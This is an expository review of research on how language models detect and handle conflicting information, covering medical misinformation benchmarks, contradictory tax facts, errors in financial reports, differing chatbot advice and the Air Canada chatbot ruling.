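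Many of these conflicts may not be strict contradictions, since a drug can lower blood pressure without preventing strokes, or help adults but not children. A useful answer has to explain why the trials disagree, which is harder than detecting the disagreement. Lan and colleagues' system had an F1 of 74.4% for detecting conflicts but only 48.2% for identifying the reasons for them.

Other conflicts come from mistakes. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* reports that reviewers who checked routine data on radiotherapy patients by hand disagreed with about 7.5% of it. Web pages can also be wrong, and a model that searches for health advice may retrieve a correct page and an incorrect one together.

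### Two pages with opposite answers

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet et al., 2026) tested this situation with 81 yes-or-no questions about treatments and health, such as "Can coffee help you lose weight?" The questions came from a public collection on health misinformation. Experts had already given each question a correct answer based on scientific evidence and labelled web pages by the answer each page favoured. The researchers made 920 cases by pairing pages that favoured opposite answers, using each page only once.

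They tested each model under five conditions:

1. The question alone
2. The question and the correct page
3. The question and the incorrect page
4. The question and both pages, with the correct one first
5. The question and both pages, with the correct one second

Every prompt told the model to answer with only "yes" or "no". The table gives the share of correct answers for six of the eight models:

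| Model | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page | Both, correct first | Both, correct second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8% | 87.6% | 41.5% | 70.2% | 63.2% |
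| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 76.7% | 54.7% | 66.0% | 68.5% |

GPT-4o scored higher with two conflicting pages than with none, whichever page came first, so it could often tell which page was right. But moving the correct page from first to second lowered its score by 13.4 points. A model that always answered "no" would have scored 73.5%, because "no" was correct in most cases.

Meditron3-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra medical training. Swapping the order of the pages changed about 10% of its answers, but its score stayed almost the same because about as many answers became correct as became incorrect.

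The extra training made Meditron3-8B much better than Llama-3.1-8B at using correct pages and resisting incorrect ones. In the Qwen pair, the medical version also used correct pages better, but incorrect pages misled it more often.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to fail by relying too much on memory than by following an incorrect page. Meditron3-8B stayed wrong after reading a correct page in 38.3% of the cases where it had been wrong without one, and an incorrect page misled it in 31.9% of the cases where it had been right. But the model was usually right without a page, so incorrect pages misled it in about a quarter of all cases, while it stayed wrong despite a correct page in only about 7%.

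The prompts told the model to answer from the text supplied, so a model that repeated an incorrect page's answer was also following instructions. The scores therefore don't separate medical judgement from instruction-following.

The yes-or-no format also makes it impossible to tell whether a model would have mentioned the conflict. When asked whether cell phones can cause cancer, Meditron3-8B correctly answered "no" in all five conditions. A user would not have seen that the probability it gave to that answer was 0.96 with the correct page but only 0.59 with the incorrect one.

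Some of the questions need a longer answer. In one coffee case, the first page recommends green coffee for weight loss, and the second denies that coffee can "magically" make people lose weight. Both could be right if coffee has a small effect.

### Newer models and false medical claims

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the open-weight models in *HealthContradict* are small. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used 10,932 multiple-choice questions from five medical datasets. For each question, a language model wrote a true sentence supporting the right answer and a false sentence supporting each wrong one. The tested models answered each question with no added text, with one false sentence, and with all the sentences together.

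The table gives the averages for 11 combinations of model and reasoning setting. "Right answers lost" is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong:

| Added text | Accuracy | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | – |
| One false sentence | 38.0% | 51.5% |
| One true sentence and all the false ones | 70.5% | 18.7% |

A single false claim did more damage than several false claims alongside a true one. The true claim may have pointed the model to the right answer, or the disagreement may have led it to weigh the claims more carefully. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because it had no condition with several false claims and no true one.

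With medium reasoning, GPT-5.4 lost 36.1% of its right answers when given a single false sentence, but only 4.2% when given all the sentences. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.4 without added text, but with a single false sentence it lost 65.0% of its right answers at high reasoning and 61.7% at low. More reasoning therefore did not reliably reduce these losses. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

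Models lost 69.5% of their right answers when a false claim was worded as if it came from a guideline or other clinical document, 65.2% when it had no stated source, and 18.5% when it was worded as coming from a patient. Being cautious about patients' claims is useful when patients misdiagnose themselves. But this part of the experiment added only false claims, so it does not show whether models would also ignore a patient who correctly points out an error in a record.

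Invented exceptions to medical rules overturned 64.1% of correct answers, while striking but irrelevant details overturned only 20.9%. Real medical rules have many exceptions, so a false exception can seem to refine what the model knows rather than contradict it.

Zhou and colleagues also tried two defences. Warning three of the models that the added text might be false cut the share of right answers lost by 10.1 to 14.0 percentage points. On a set of especially hard questions, letting Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web cut its share of right answers lost from 81.5% to 16.1%. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still lost 40.7% with search.

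A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 of the answers that models gave after reading a false claim. They judged that 34 (38.2%) were wrong, had adopted the false claim and could cause serious harm. The reviewed answers were wrong more often than those in the full test (84% compared with 62%), so the 38.2% figure can't be used to estimate how often such answers are dangerous. The panel also found that in about 16% of the test items they checked, the original answer was no longer clearly right after the false sentence was added, so some apparent failures may be faults in the test.

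### Asking models to look for false claims

In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues asked models directly whether medical texts contained false information. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a summary of the study, reports more than 3.4 million prompts to 20 models, but *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, reports nine models.

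The researchers used real hospital discharge notes, 140 pieces of misinformation from social media, and invented clinical scenarios. Two physicians added one false recommendation to each discharge note. Physicians also chose the pieces of misinformation and checked the scenarios.

According to Science-Based Medicine, the models accepted 32% of the false claims when the prompt was neutral. The rate was 46% for discharge notes and 9% for social media. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% overall, while some small models accepted more than half. Several models accepted one discharge note's false advice to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus.

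Formal language may make false claims more convincing, but the discharge notes and social-media posts also differed in what they claimed. One post recommended putting garlic in the rectum, which may be easier to reject than advice to drink milk. *MedMisBench* provides better evidence that the apparent source matters, because Zhou and colleagues assigned sources to claims at random.

In Omar and colleagues' study, adding a senior doctor's endorsement raised acceptance only from 32% to 35%. The effect was larger in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, which tested five models on dental diagnoses. The odds that a model would accept a wrong diagnosis were 2.92 times as high when the prompt attributed it to a specialist. With the endorsement, only 35.5% of the models' diagnoses were correct. The models' stated confidence did not differ significantly between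 right and wrong answers, so it would not have helped a user spot the errors.

In Omar and colleagues' study, models with medical training did consistently worse than general ones, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, which reposts a *Lancet* article. Meditron3-8B's advantage over Llama-3.1-8B may therefore not extend to other medical models.

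The study also could not measure how often models wrongly flag accurate text, because every text contained a false claim. A model that rejected all medical advice would have had a perfect score.

These studies do not show that an undisclosed conflict has injured anyone. Zhou and colleagues' panel rated potential harm, and Omar and colleagues did not investigate health outcomes.

### Conflicting answers in Google searches

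Ordinary search results can also contain conflicting health advice. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* examined 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care, run on two days in April 2025. An AI Overview, which a language model writes from several web pages, appeared in 84% of searches. A featured snippet, which quotes a website, appeared in 32.5%.

The two boxes were inconsistent in about a third of the searches that showed both. The rate was 40.7% when the researchers compared only the text that Google highlights in each box, which is all a hurried reader might read. Questions beginning with "when" often produced different numbers. For example, one box gave about six months as the age when babies can start eating cereal, while the other gave seven or eight months.

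Direct contradictions were rare overall, but they occurred in 11.1% of the pairs for yes-or-no questions. In one search, the overview described feta as potentially unsafe during pregnancy, while the snippet listed it among safe dairy foods. In another, the overview called lunch meat generally safe and recommended heating it, but the snippet called deli meat unsafe.

Missing conditions may explain both conflicts. Feta made from unpasteurised milk can carry *Listeria*, bacteria that can cause miscarriage, so the answer may depend on whether the milk was pasteurised. The answer about meat may depend on whether it is heated. A reader who saw only one box would not know there was a condition to check.

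About 89% of the overviews and 93% of the snippets did not advise readers to consult a health professional. Such advice would help, but readers would not learn from it that the other box gave a different answer. The audit cites a 2024 survey in which more than 80% of pregnant women said online information had a medium to very high influence on their decisions, while only 42% checked it with their doctors.

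Google had also generated 157 overviews that it hid from users. When a hidden overview shared a page with a snippet, the two were consistent 31% of the time, compared with 67% for visible overviews. Google's filtering removed some conflicting answers, though this does not prove that Google checks for conflicts. The hidden overviews were also less relevant to the searches, and some contained anti-vaccination content.

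### Asking a chatbot to check its own answer

A user who doubts an answer can ask the chatbot to look for contradictions in it. Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) tried this in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, using a realistic but invented case. A 23-year-old woman who takes isotretinoin for acne, a drug that can cause severe birth defects, thinks she might be pregnant and asks what to do.

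GPT-4o's answer first advised her to stop the drug if a pregnancy test was positive, but its conclusion advised her to stop immediately. The researchers then gave GPT-4o two prompts, one to check the facts in its answer and one to find inconsistencies or contradictions. Three pharmacists checked the same answer by hand:

| | GPT-4o | Pharmacists |
|---|---|---|
| Claims identified | 13 | 16 |
| Claims judged true | 13 | 13 |
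| Claims judged mostly true | 0 | 3 |
| Time for the fact-check | 42 seconds | 18 minutes on average |
| Found the conflicting advice on isotretinoin | No | Yes |

When prompted for contradictions, GPT-4o instead listed suggested additions to the answer, such as more sensitive pregnancy tests and mental health support. The pharmacists judged that the woman should stop isotretinoin without waiting for a test or an appointment. They also found that the answer understated the importance of folic acid in pregnancy.

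GPT-4o's fact-check agreed with the pharmacists 86% of the time, by the researchers' count. That figure gives no extra weight to the advice on isotretinoin, the most urgent part of the answer. In a separate test, GPT-4o agreed with the pharmacists on all 20 medical statements, but the statements were unrelated, so it did not have to compare one piece of advice with another.

The self-check failed in only one scenario, with a model from 2024, so the study can't tell us how often current models would miss such a contradiction. But the failure does show that finding no contradiction in a self-check is not enough reason to follow medical advice.

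### Contradictions within a patient's record

A consistent answer can still be unsafe if it comes from an inconsistent record. According to *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, templates and copy-and-paste have filled clinical notes with redundant text. An old mistake may therefore appear many times but its correction only once, and models tend to favour repeated statements.

Electronic health records usually include both written notes and structured tables of medicines, test results and diagnoses. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) tests whether models can find disagreements between the two. It counts a note as inconsistent if the tables contain different information or none at all, but a missing entry doesn't contradict the note. For example, a doctor might write that a patient takes ibuprofen bought at a supermarket, which no one has added to the medication table.

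*Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) describes a system that compares what a patient tells a health chatbot with the patient's record and labels the result as an agreement, a contradiction or a gap. The system also rates the possible harm and marks anything that poses an immediate risk. It gives a two-year-old medication list less weight than a recent one, but it does not discount a recorded allergy because of its age.

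Other systems use fixed rules. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a program that compares AI-written summaries with patients' medical records. It checks numbers, dates and negations, and looks for conditions that cannot occur together. One rule is that pneumonia implies antibiotics, so the program flags a summary that mentions pneumonia but omits the antibiotic in the record. This rule can catch a serious omission, but viral pneumonia may not need antibiotics.

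The review *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* found only two studies that used AI to look for discrepancies between medication lists. One compared clinical notes with discharge prescriptions, and the other compared a list that AI had extracted with one that patients had entered. Patients' own lists matter because a prescription does not show whether someone takes the drug.

In the radiotherapy study, 8.6% of the values a language model extracted from medical notes differed from the routine data. The routine data also contained errors, so either source could have been wrong.

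### A record with two allergy entries

Suppose a patient's allergy list includes penicillin, with a rash in 2014 as the reaction, but a hospital note from last month records "no known drug allergies". Her doctor has just prescribed amoxicillin for a chest infection, and she asks an AI system with access to her record whether she can take it.

One possible answer is "Yes, you can take amoxicillin. You have no known drug allergies." This relies on the newer entry without mentioning the older one. Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, so if the older entry is right, taking it could cause a dangerous reaction. The patient would have no reason to question the answer.

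A better answer would be:

> Don't take the amoxicillin yet. It is a type of penicillin, and your record conflicts on whether you are allergic. Your allergy list includes penicillin, with a rash in 2014, but a hospital note from last month has "no known drug allergies". Call your doctor or pharmacist today and tell them about both entries. If they can't rule out an allergy, ask about an antibiotic unrelated to penicillin. If you're getting worse quickly or having trouble breathing, get emergency care now.

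This answer names both entries and gives advice that is reasonable whichever is correct. She avoids the drug if she is allergic and loses a few hours if she isn't. Calling today matters because an untreated infection could also harm her.

The doctor or pharmacist needs to find out what happened in 2014, whether the patient has taken penicillin since, and whether anyone has tested her for an allergy. The entries may not strictly contradict each other, because "no known drug allergies" describes only what the hospital knew. The note's author may have missed the allergy list or copied the phrase from a template. Or a test may have ruled out the allergy without anyone updating the list.

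The system could also silently choose the older entry and answer, "No, you are allergic to penicillin." This would protect her from a reaction, but it could deny her the most suitable antibiotic now and in future. Many people with a recorded penicillin allergy turn out not to have one when doctors test them. Telling her about the conflict gives her doctor a chance to check whether she is allergic and correct the record.

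## Contradictory facts in tax and financial answers

Tax calculations depend on facts such as income, marital status and number of dependents, and a client's papers may contain conflicting information about any of them. For example, a married couple in the United States can file jointly or separately for a given year, but not both, and the choice affects how much they owe. If a program receives papers that list both filing statuses and returns only a single amount, the client has no reason to question it.

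Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, tested how six models handle such cases. They started with 91 short descriptions of invented taxpayers from SARA, a standard test of reasoning about US tax law, and made two kinds of faulty case:

- **Missing fact (78 cases):** they removed a number that the calculation needs, such as the taxpayer's income.
- **Contradiction (108 cases):** they added a sentence that negated a stated fact about marital status (49 cases), filing status (38) or dependents (21).

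The researchers checked every faulty case by hand and removed eight in which the added sentence did not conflict with the rest. They did not plant conflicting numbers, because a reader might take a second figure for an update or an approximation. The results therefore do not show how models would handle two different incomes for the same person.

### Alice and Bob

In one case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017 and her husband Bob earned nothing. They filed separately, and Alice owed $6,621, which GPT-5 mini calculated correctly. When the researchers replaced her income with "Alice had income", the model declined to answer. When they restored the income and added a sentence saying that the couple filed jointly, it returned $6,621 again.

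The prompt told the models to return an amount in dollars, or "null" if the facts did not determine one. Each model went through all the cases three times, and an amount within 10% of the right one counted as correct:

| Model | Correct on clean cases | Declined, missing fact | Declined, contradiction | Gave the clean answer despite the contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 64.5% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
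| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 27.4% | 14.8% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 92.3% | 4.6% | 76.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 67.5% | 0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 59.8% | 7.4% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 85.0% | 43.2% | 7.4% |

The four models that did well on clean cases declined to answer at most 15% of the contradictory ones. In 63% to 76% of the contradictory cases, they gave the same answer they would have given without the contradiction. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered without reasoning first and couldn't write out their working because the format allowed only a number, which may partly explain their low scores on clean cases.

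Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing income leaves the model with nothing to calculate from, while a contradiction gives it two values to choose between. The models gave the clean answer in at most 1.3% of the cases with a missing fact. That is weak evidence of caution, because no model could work out $6,621 without knowing Alice's income. Qwen3.7-Plus declined to answer in only about a quarter of these cases and answered $0 in nearly half.

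The results also don't prove that the models overlooked the contradictions. The models could return only a number or "null", so they couldn't give an amount with a warning, and the researchers did not examine the models' reasoning traces.

### The contradiction gate

In a separate request, the researchers gave each model the same law, case and question but asked only whether the facts were complete and consistent. The possible answers were "none" (no defect), "missing" and "contradiction". The four accurate models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. In the Alice and Bob case, GPT-5 mini wrote that the couple could not have filed both jointly and separately.

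This is another case of the gap between noticing a conflict and telling the user about it. Sadowski and Chudziak used the second request to build what they call a contradiction gate:

1. The model solves the case and returns an amount or "null".
2. In a parallel request, the same model checks the facts and returns a label.
3. If the label is "contradiction", the program replaces the amount with "null". Otherwise, it keeps the model's original answer.

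| Model | Contradictions flagged | Clean cases wrongly flagged | Contradictory cases declined with the gate | Accuracy lost on clean cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 77.2% | 5.5% | 77.2% | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 75.3% | 0.7% | 77.8% | 0.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 0% | 79.9% | 0 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.0% | 4.4% | 83.0% | 4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.5% | 0% | 70.7% | 0 points |
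| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.2% | 4.4% | 78.4% | 0 points |

The gate lowers accuracy only when it discards a correct answer, so it can raise false flags without reducing accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 4.4% of clean cases but lost no accuracy, because it had not answered any of those cases correctly.

The gate ignores the "missing" label because the models often declined cases with a missing fact anyway, and acting on the label would have mixed those refusals with the gate's effect on contradictions. The label would also have been a poor warning, since the models gave it to 80% of the clean cases, noting, for example, that a description left out the taxpayer's age or itemised deductions. A gate that also acted on this label would have rejected more than 80% of the clean cases.

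A second request might help only because it gives the model another try. To test this, the researchers compared each accurate model's three answers to the same case and treated any disagreement as a warning. This caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged 3% to 14% of the cases without one. The check misses a contradiction when a model settles it the same way every time, as with the self-consistent errors described earlier. However, four of the six models ran at a setting that removes most of the randomness from their answers, so more varied sampling might have caught more.

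The share of contradictions that the four accurate models flagged depended heavily on the kind of fact:

| Conflict about | Cases | Flagged by the four accurate models |
|---|---|---|
| Filing status | 38 | 95–97% |
| Marital status | 49 | 78–83% |
| Dependents | 21 | 30–59% |

Many of the conflicts about dependents are not strict contradictions. A case might include the facts that a taxpayer has a child and that she has no dependents. Both can be true, because a child counts as a dependent only if tests of age, residence and support are met. A model may therefore be right not to label such a pair a contradiction. Without these 21 cases, the four models' detection rates would be 86% to 89%.

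The gate is also limited because the same model solves the case and checks it, so a blind spot can affect both steps. The cases are much tidier than a real client's papers and cover only US federal income tax. Several of the companies have since released stronger models, which may do better at both tasks.

### How many flags would be right

The six models flagged an average of 77% of contradictory cases and 2.5% of clean ones. The study did not measure how many real files contain a contradiction, but for 10,000 files the numbers would be roughly as follows:

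| | 5% contain a contradiction | 1% contain a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Files with a contradiction | 500 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 385 | 77 |
| False flags | 238 | 248 |
| Share of flags that are right | 62% | 24% |
| Contradictions missed | 115 | 23 |

If only 1% of files contain a contradiction, about three in four flags would be false. A tax adviser might still accept this, because staff would have to check only 325 of the 10,000 files.

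Gemini 2.5 Flash raised no false flags on the 91 clean cases, but with so few cases, its actual false-flag rate could be as high as about 4%. At that rate, if 1% of files contained a contradiction, fewer than one in five of its flags would be right.

### Contradictions in financial reports

A company's annual report often repeats a figure in its text and tables. To check that the values agree, a program first has to identify which figures refer to the same thing. *Towards automating Numerical Consistency Checks in Financial Reports* (2022) describes KPI-Check, a system that matched figures with an F1 of 73%. A wrong match can create a false contradiction, for example if the program compares a whole company's revenue with one division's.

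Deußer and colleagues followed in 2023 with *Contradiction detection in financial reports*. More recent work has tested general language models on whole documents. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025), experts inserted inconsistencies into long professional documents, including financial ones. GPT-5, the best model, found 64% of the inserted inconsistencies. According to Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), the top models also found inconsistencies the original authors had missed.

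*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people. The researchers used GPT-4o to plant errors in 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese, and had experts check the results. The hardest category, reasoning errors, includes contradictory clauses and conflicting figures. In one document, the text gives growth as 10.9%, but the table shows 5.7%.

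GPT-4o, the best model in this test, found 57% of the reasoning errors, while the human reviewers found 44%. But only 28% of its flags were right, compared with 85% of theirs. A flag counted as right only if it had both the correct sentence and the correct type of error, so some of the "wrong" flags may have pointed to real errors. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had written the errors. Newer models may do much better.

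False flags were a much bigger problem in *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026), which tested models on the accounts of 43 large American companies and 62 altered versions with one wrong figure each. The prompt listed relationships to check, such as whether items add up to their subtotal. Nine of the 14 models wrongly flagged at least 95% of the unaltered accounts, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged all of them.

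Most of these false flags came from mistaking real differences between figures for errors, not from bad arithmetic. For example, GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, and got $18.2 billion. It then reported an error because the accounts listed total current assets of $35.0 billion. The accounts were a simplified version that left out some of the other assets. At least 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false flags were of this kind.

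The models in the tax study also treated omitted information as a defect, but they could label it "missing" instead of "contradiction". Panda's prompt asked only whether the accounts contained an error. A separate label for incomplete accounts might have prevented many of the false flags, though Panda did not test this. The checklist may also have encouraged the models to assume that each list was complete.

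One model, Claude Sonnet 4, found all 62 altered figures without flagging any of the original accounts. Some of the altered figures were easy to spot because they had decimals, such as $534.66 million in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded them, the model found 79% and still flagged none of the original accounts.

A program with 15 fixed accounting rules also raised no false flags, but it found only 52% of the altered figures. With 30 rules, it caught every error but also flagged every unaltered set of accounts. Some of the added rules worked only if the accounts listed every item, and these accounts did not.

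In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that models had trouble explaining the errors they detected and citing the accounting standards involved. In *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text*, Kumar, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort inconsistencies into 11 types, such as conflicting dates or conflicting policies. GPT-5.4 chose the right type 61% of the time. Every passage contained an inconsistency, so the test didn't measure whether models could detect one. Language models wrote all the passages and labels, and no human checked them.

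### Loan files with conflicting account numbers

People too can miss contradictions in financial documents. For *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) used AI to change the names, addresses and identifying numbers in 47 real documents, such as bank statements and tax forms, producing 134 forged files for three invented loan applicants. The editing left some contradictions, such as two different account numbers in one statement, which the researchers deliberately kept.

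Three people with experience of reviewing loan applications each checked one applicant's files. Nobody told them that the files were forged, though their task included looking for signs that documents were not authentic. They raised a concern that matched a real alteration in only 14 of 132 judgements:

| Contradiction in the file | Judgements | Noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Within the file itself | 23 | 9 (39%) |
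| Only with another file | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

All 14 concerns were about conflicting numbers. The reviewers also thought some statements looked edited, but the genuine documents had the same features. No reviewer noticed that account numbers on bank statements differed from those on payslips. CLASH, the system for checking policies, was also worse at finding contradictions between documents than within one.

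The study had only three reviewers, so it cannot show how often loan staff in general miss contradictions. Each reviewer earned $25 or $30 for checking more than 40 files, so they may have worked quickly. The study also comes from a fraud-detection firm, which has an interest in showing that human review is not enough. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a person will catch whatever an AI system misses.

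### Questions with missing premises

A financial question may also leave out information the answer depends on, such as which accounting standard applies. *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on this problem. The researchers collected 1,178 exam-style questions in English and Chinese, then made 842 incomplete versions by removing a necessary condition.

One question asks the model to choose how far a bond's yield will fall, given that its total return is expected to be close to zero, but doesn't include enough information to calculate the answer. GPT-5.1-mini still chose 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points), with a stated confidence of 85. It explained that 10 or 20 would not be enough and 30 would be too much.

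According to the paper's abstract, performance dropped consistently when conditions were missing, but the detailed results are more mixed. On the English questions, all five general-purpose models scored higher on the incomplete versions than on the complete ones. On the Chinese questions, three scored higher and two scored lower. The incomplete questions still had an answer marked as correct, so a model could score well by guessing the missing condition. These scores do not show whether a model noticed that something was missing.

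A second test is more informative. Dai and colleagues replaced the answer marked as correct with "none of the above", then checked whether the model's explanation identified the missing condition:

| Model | English: chose "none of the above" | English: identified what was missing | Chinese: chose "none of the above" | Chinese: identified what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1-7B | 84.5% | 42.5% | 77.7% | 41.1% |
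| DianJin-R1-32B | 88.3% | 29.2% | 77.7% | 5.7% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 89.1% | 20.7% | 84.6% | 1.1% |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 84.7% | 8.4% | 61.7% | 5.1% |

The models usually chose the right option but rarely gave the right reason. A user who gets such an answer knows that something is wrong with the question but not what information to add. The gate for tax cases has a similar weakness, because Alice would not know from "null" alone that she should check how she and Bob filed.

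### Different advice from different chatbots

In a study published in June 2026, Swarn Chatterjee and colleagues at the University of Georgia gave seven chatbots the same three personal finance questions. One was how much a 30-year-old with a $100,000 income, an unemployed spouse and two children should keep in emergency savings. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026), the university's account of the study, reports that Claude recommended $37,500, about $10,000 more than the other chatbots' average.

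The products disagree with each other here, which is different from one product contradicting itself. Claude's figure is about four and a half months of the person's gross pay, and the others' average is a little over three months. Two human advisers could disagree in the same way and both give sensible advice. A chatbot would contradict itself if it described $37,500 as the minimum for this family in one sentence and as more than they need in another.

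All seven chatbots recommended withdrawing 4% from retirement savings. This traditional rule of thumb probably appears often in their training text, so their agreement is weak evidence that it suits a particular retiree.

The researchers also changed the person's race and gender while keeping everything else the same. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans. Meta AI suggested portfolios with fewer stocks for women. Each of these products gave inconsistent advice, which may be unfair even if each recommendation is reasonable by itself. Researchers have to run each version many times to separate bias from the usual variation between repeated answers, and Peat does not mention any repeats.

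*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor: Same Client, Different Advice* (2026) used a larger and more controlled test. GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each chose a conservative, balanced or aggressive portfolio for the same 1,000 invented investors. Because the options were fixed, differences in wording could not be mistaken for disagreement.

The same AI system can also give different answers to the same question. InvestmentNews' *AI platforms are giving ultra-wealthy families flawed financial answers, study finds* describes an audit in which a system could recommend different financial advisers each time. Two different lists don't necessarily contradict each other, because both may contain good advisers. But some lists were wrong regardless, because they included firms that no longer offered the services in question.

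### When a chatbot contradicts its own company

A company may be legally responsible if its chatbot contradicts its published terms. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Its answer linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out such requests after travel.

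Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

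The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned an air fare rather than financial advice. A bank could face a similar claim if its chatbot quoted a lower fee than the one in its published terms and a customer relied on that quote, but the outcome would depend on local law. The ruling does not support a claim based only on two companies' chatbots recommending different amounts of emergency savings.

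American financial regulators have also applied existing rules to chatbots. In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that banks could break the law if their chatbots gave customers inaccurate information. In 2024, FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms, reminded its members that its rules apply when they use generative AI. Those rules prohibit misleading statements to customers, which could include a chatbot's answer that contradicts the firm's own terms.

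## What to do once a conflict is found

Even if Air Canada's chatbot had detected that its answer contradicted the airline's website, it would have needed a rule for what to tell Jake Moffatt. It could have chosen one version, presented both, asked him a question, declined to answer or transferred him to a member of staff.

Choosing one claim works best when the evidence clearly favours it. A 60-year-old American who asks about vitamin D needs to know the current recommendation of 600 IU, and the 1997 figure would only distract her. But if the system chooses wrongly and doesn't mention the alternative, she has no reason to check.

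Presenting both claims suits a real dispute, such as the one between the British and American committees over how much vitamin D the body needs. But the user then has to judge between them, often with less expertise than the system. If one claim is false, putting it next to a true one also makes it look more credible than it is.

Sometimes the system can resolve a conflict by asking the user. Alice knows how she and Bob filed their taxes, so one question would settle her case. But a patient with conflicting allergy entries may not remember what happened in 2014, and few people want to be asked about every small discrepancy.

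Abstaining makes sense when a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer, which is the reasoning behind the contradiction gate for tax cases. But the user then loses any reliable information the system had, and the delay can also be harmful.

A pharmacist or accountant can look beyond the documents, for example by phoning the hospital that wrote a note. This is slow and expensive, and people miss contradictions too, as the loan reviewers did.

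A system can also combine these responses. In the amoxicillin example, the suggested answer was to disclose the conflict and refer the patient to a doctor or pharmacist.

### Trust in the context as a prior

In May 2024, Google's search engine advised people to add glue to pizza sauce, repeating a joke from an online forum. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) uses this case to argue against any fixed rule for conflicts between the context and a model's memory, since a system that always follows the context will repeat jokes and one that always follows memory will ignore corrections.

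They treat the choice as a problem in probability. The prior is how often the context is right in a particular setting, before anyone looks at the case in hand. Evidence about the case then raises or lowers it. Let C mean that the context is right, M that the model's memory is right, and E the evidence. When the two disagree:

P(C | E) / P(M | E) = [P(C) / P(M)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | M)]

The left side is the odds in favour of the context after seeing the evidence. The first bracket is the prior odds, and the second is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the context were right than if memory were right.

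Suppose the evidence is 20 times as likely if memory is right. The second bracket is then 1/20. If exactly one of the two sources is right, the results for three priors are:

| Prior that the context is right | Prior odds | Odds after the evidence | Probability that the context is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 20 | 31% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 99 to 20 | 83% |

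The same evidence can overturn a 90% prior but not a 99% one. A model whose memory conflicts with a claim could therefore need to give opposite answers depending on whether the claim came from a hospital's checked drug database or an open web search.

The prior has to be the context's reliability in cases of conflict, which is usually lower than its overall reliability. If a system's documents are right 90% of the time and its model is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, then only the document is right in 18% of cases and only the model in 8%. When exactly one of them is right, the prior for the document is therefore about 69%, and the 20-to-1 evidence would lower it to about 10%.

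Measuring the strength of the evidence is harder, because a model can repeat the same error every time. Its consistency counts as 20-to-1 evidence for its memory over the context only if past tests show that such consistency is 20 times as likely when the memory is right as when the context is right.

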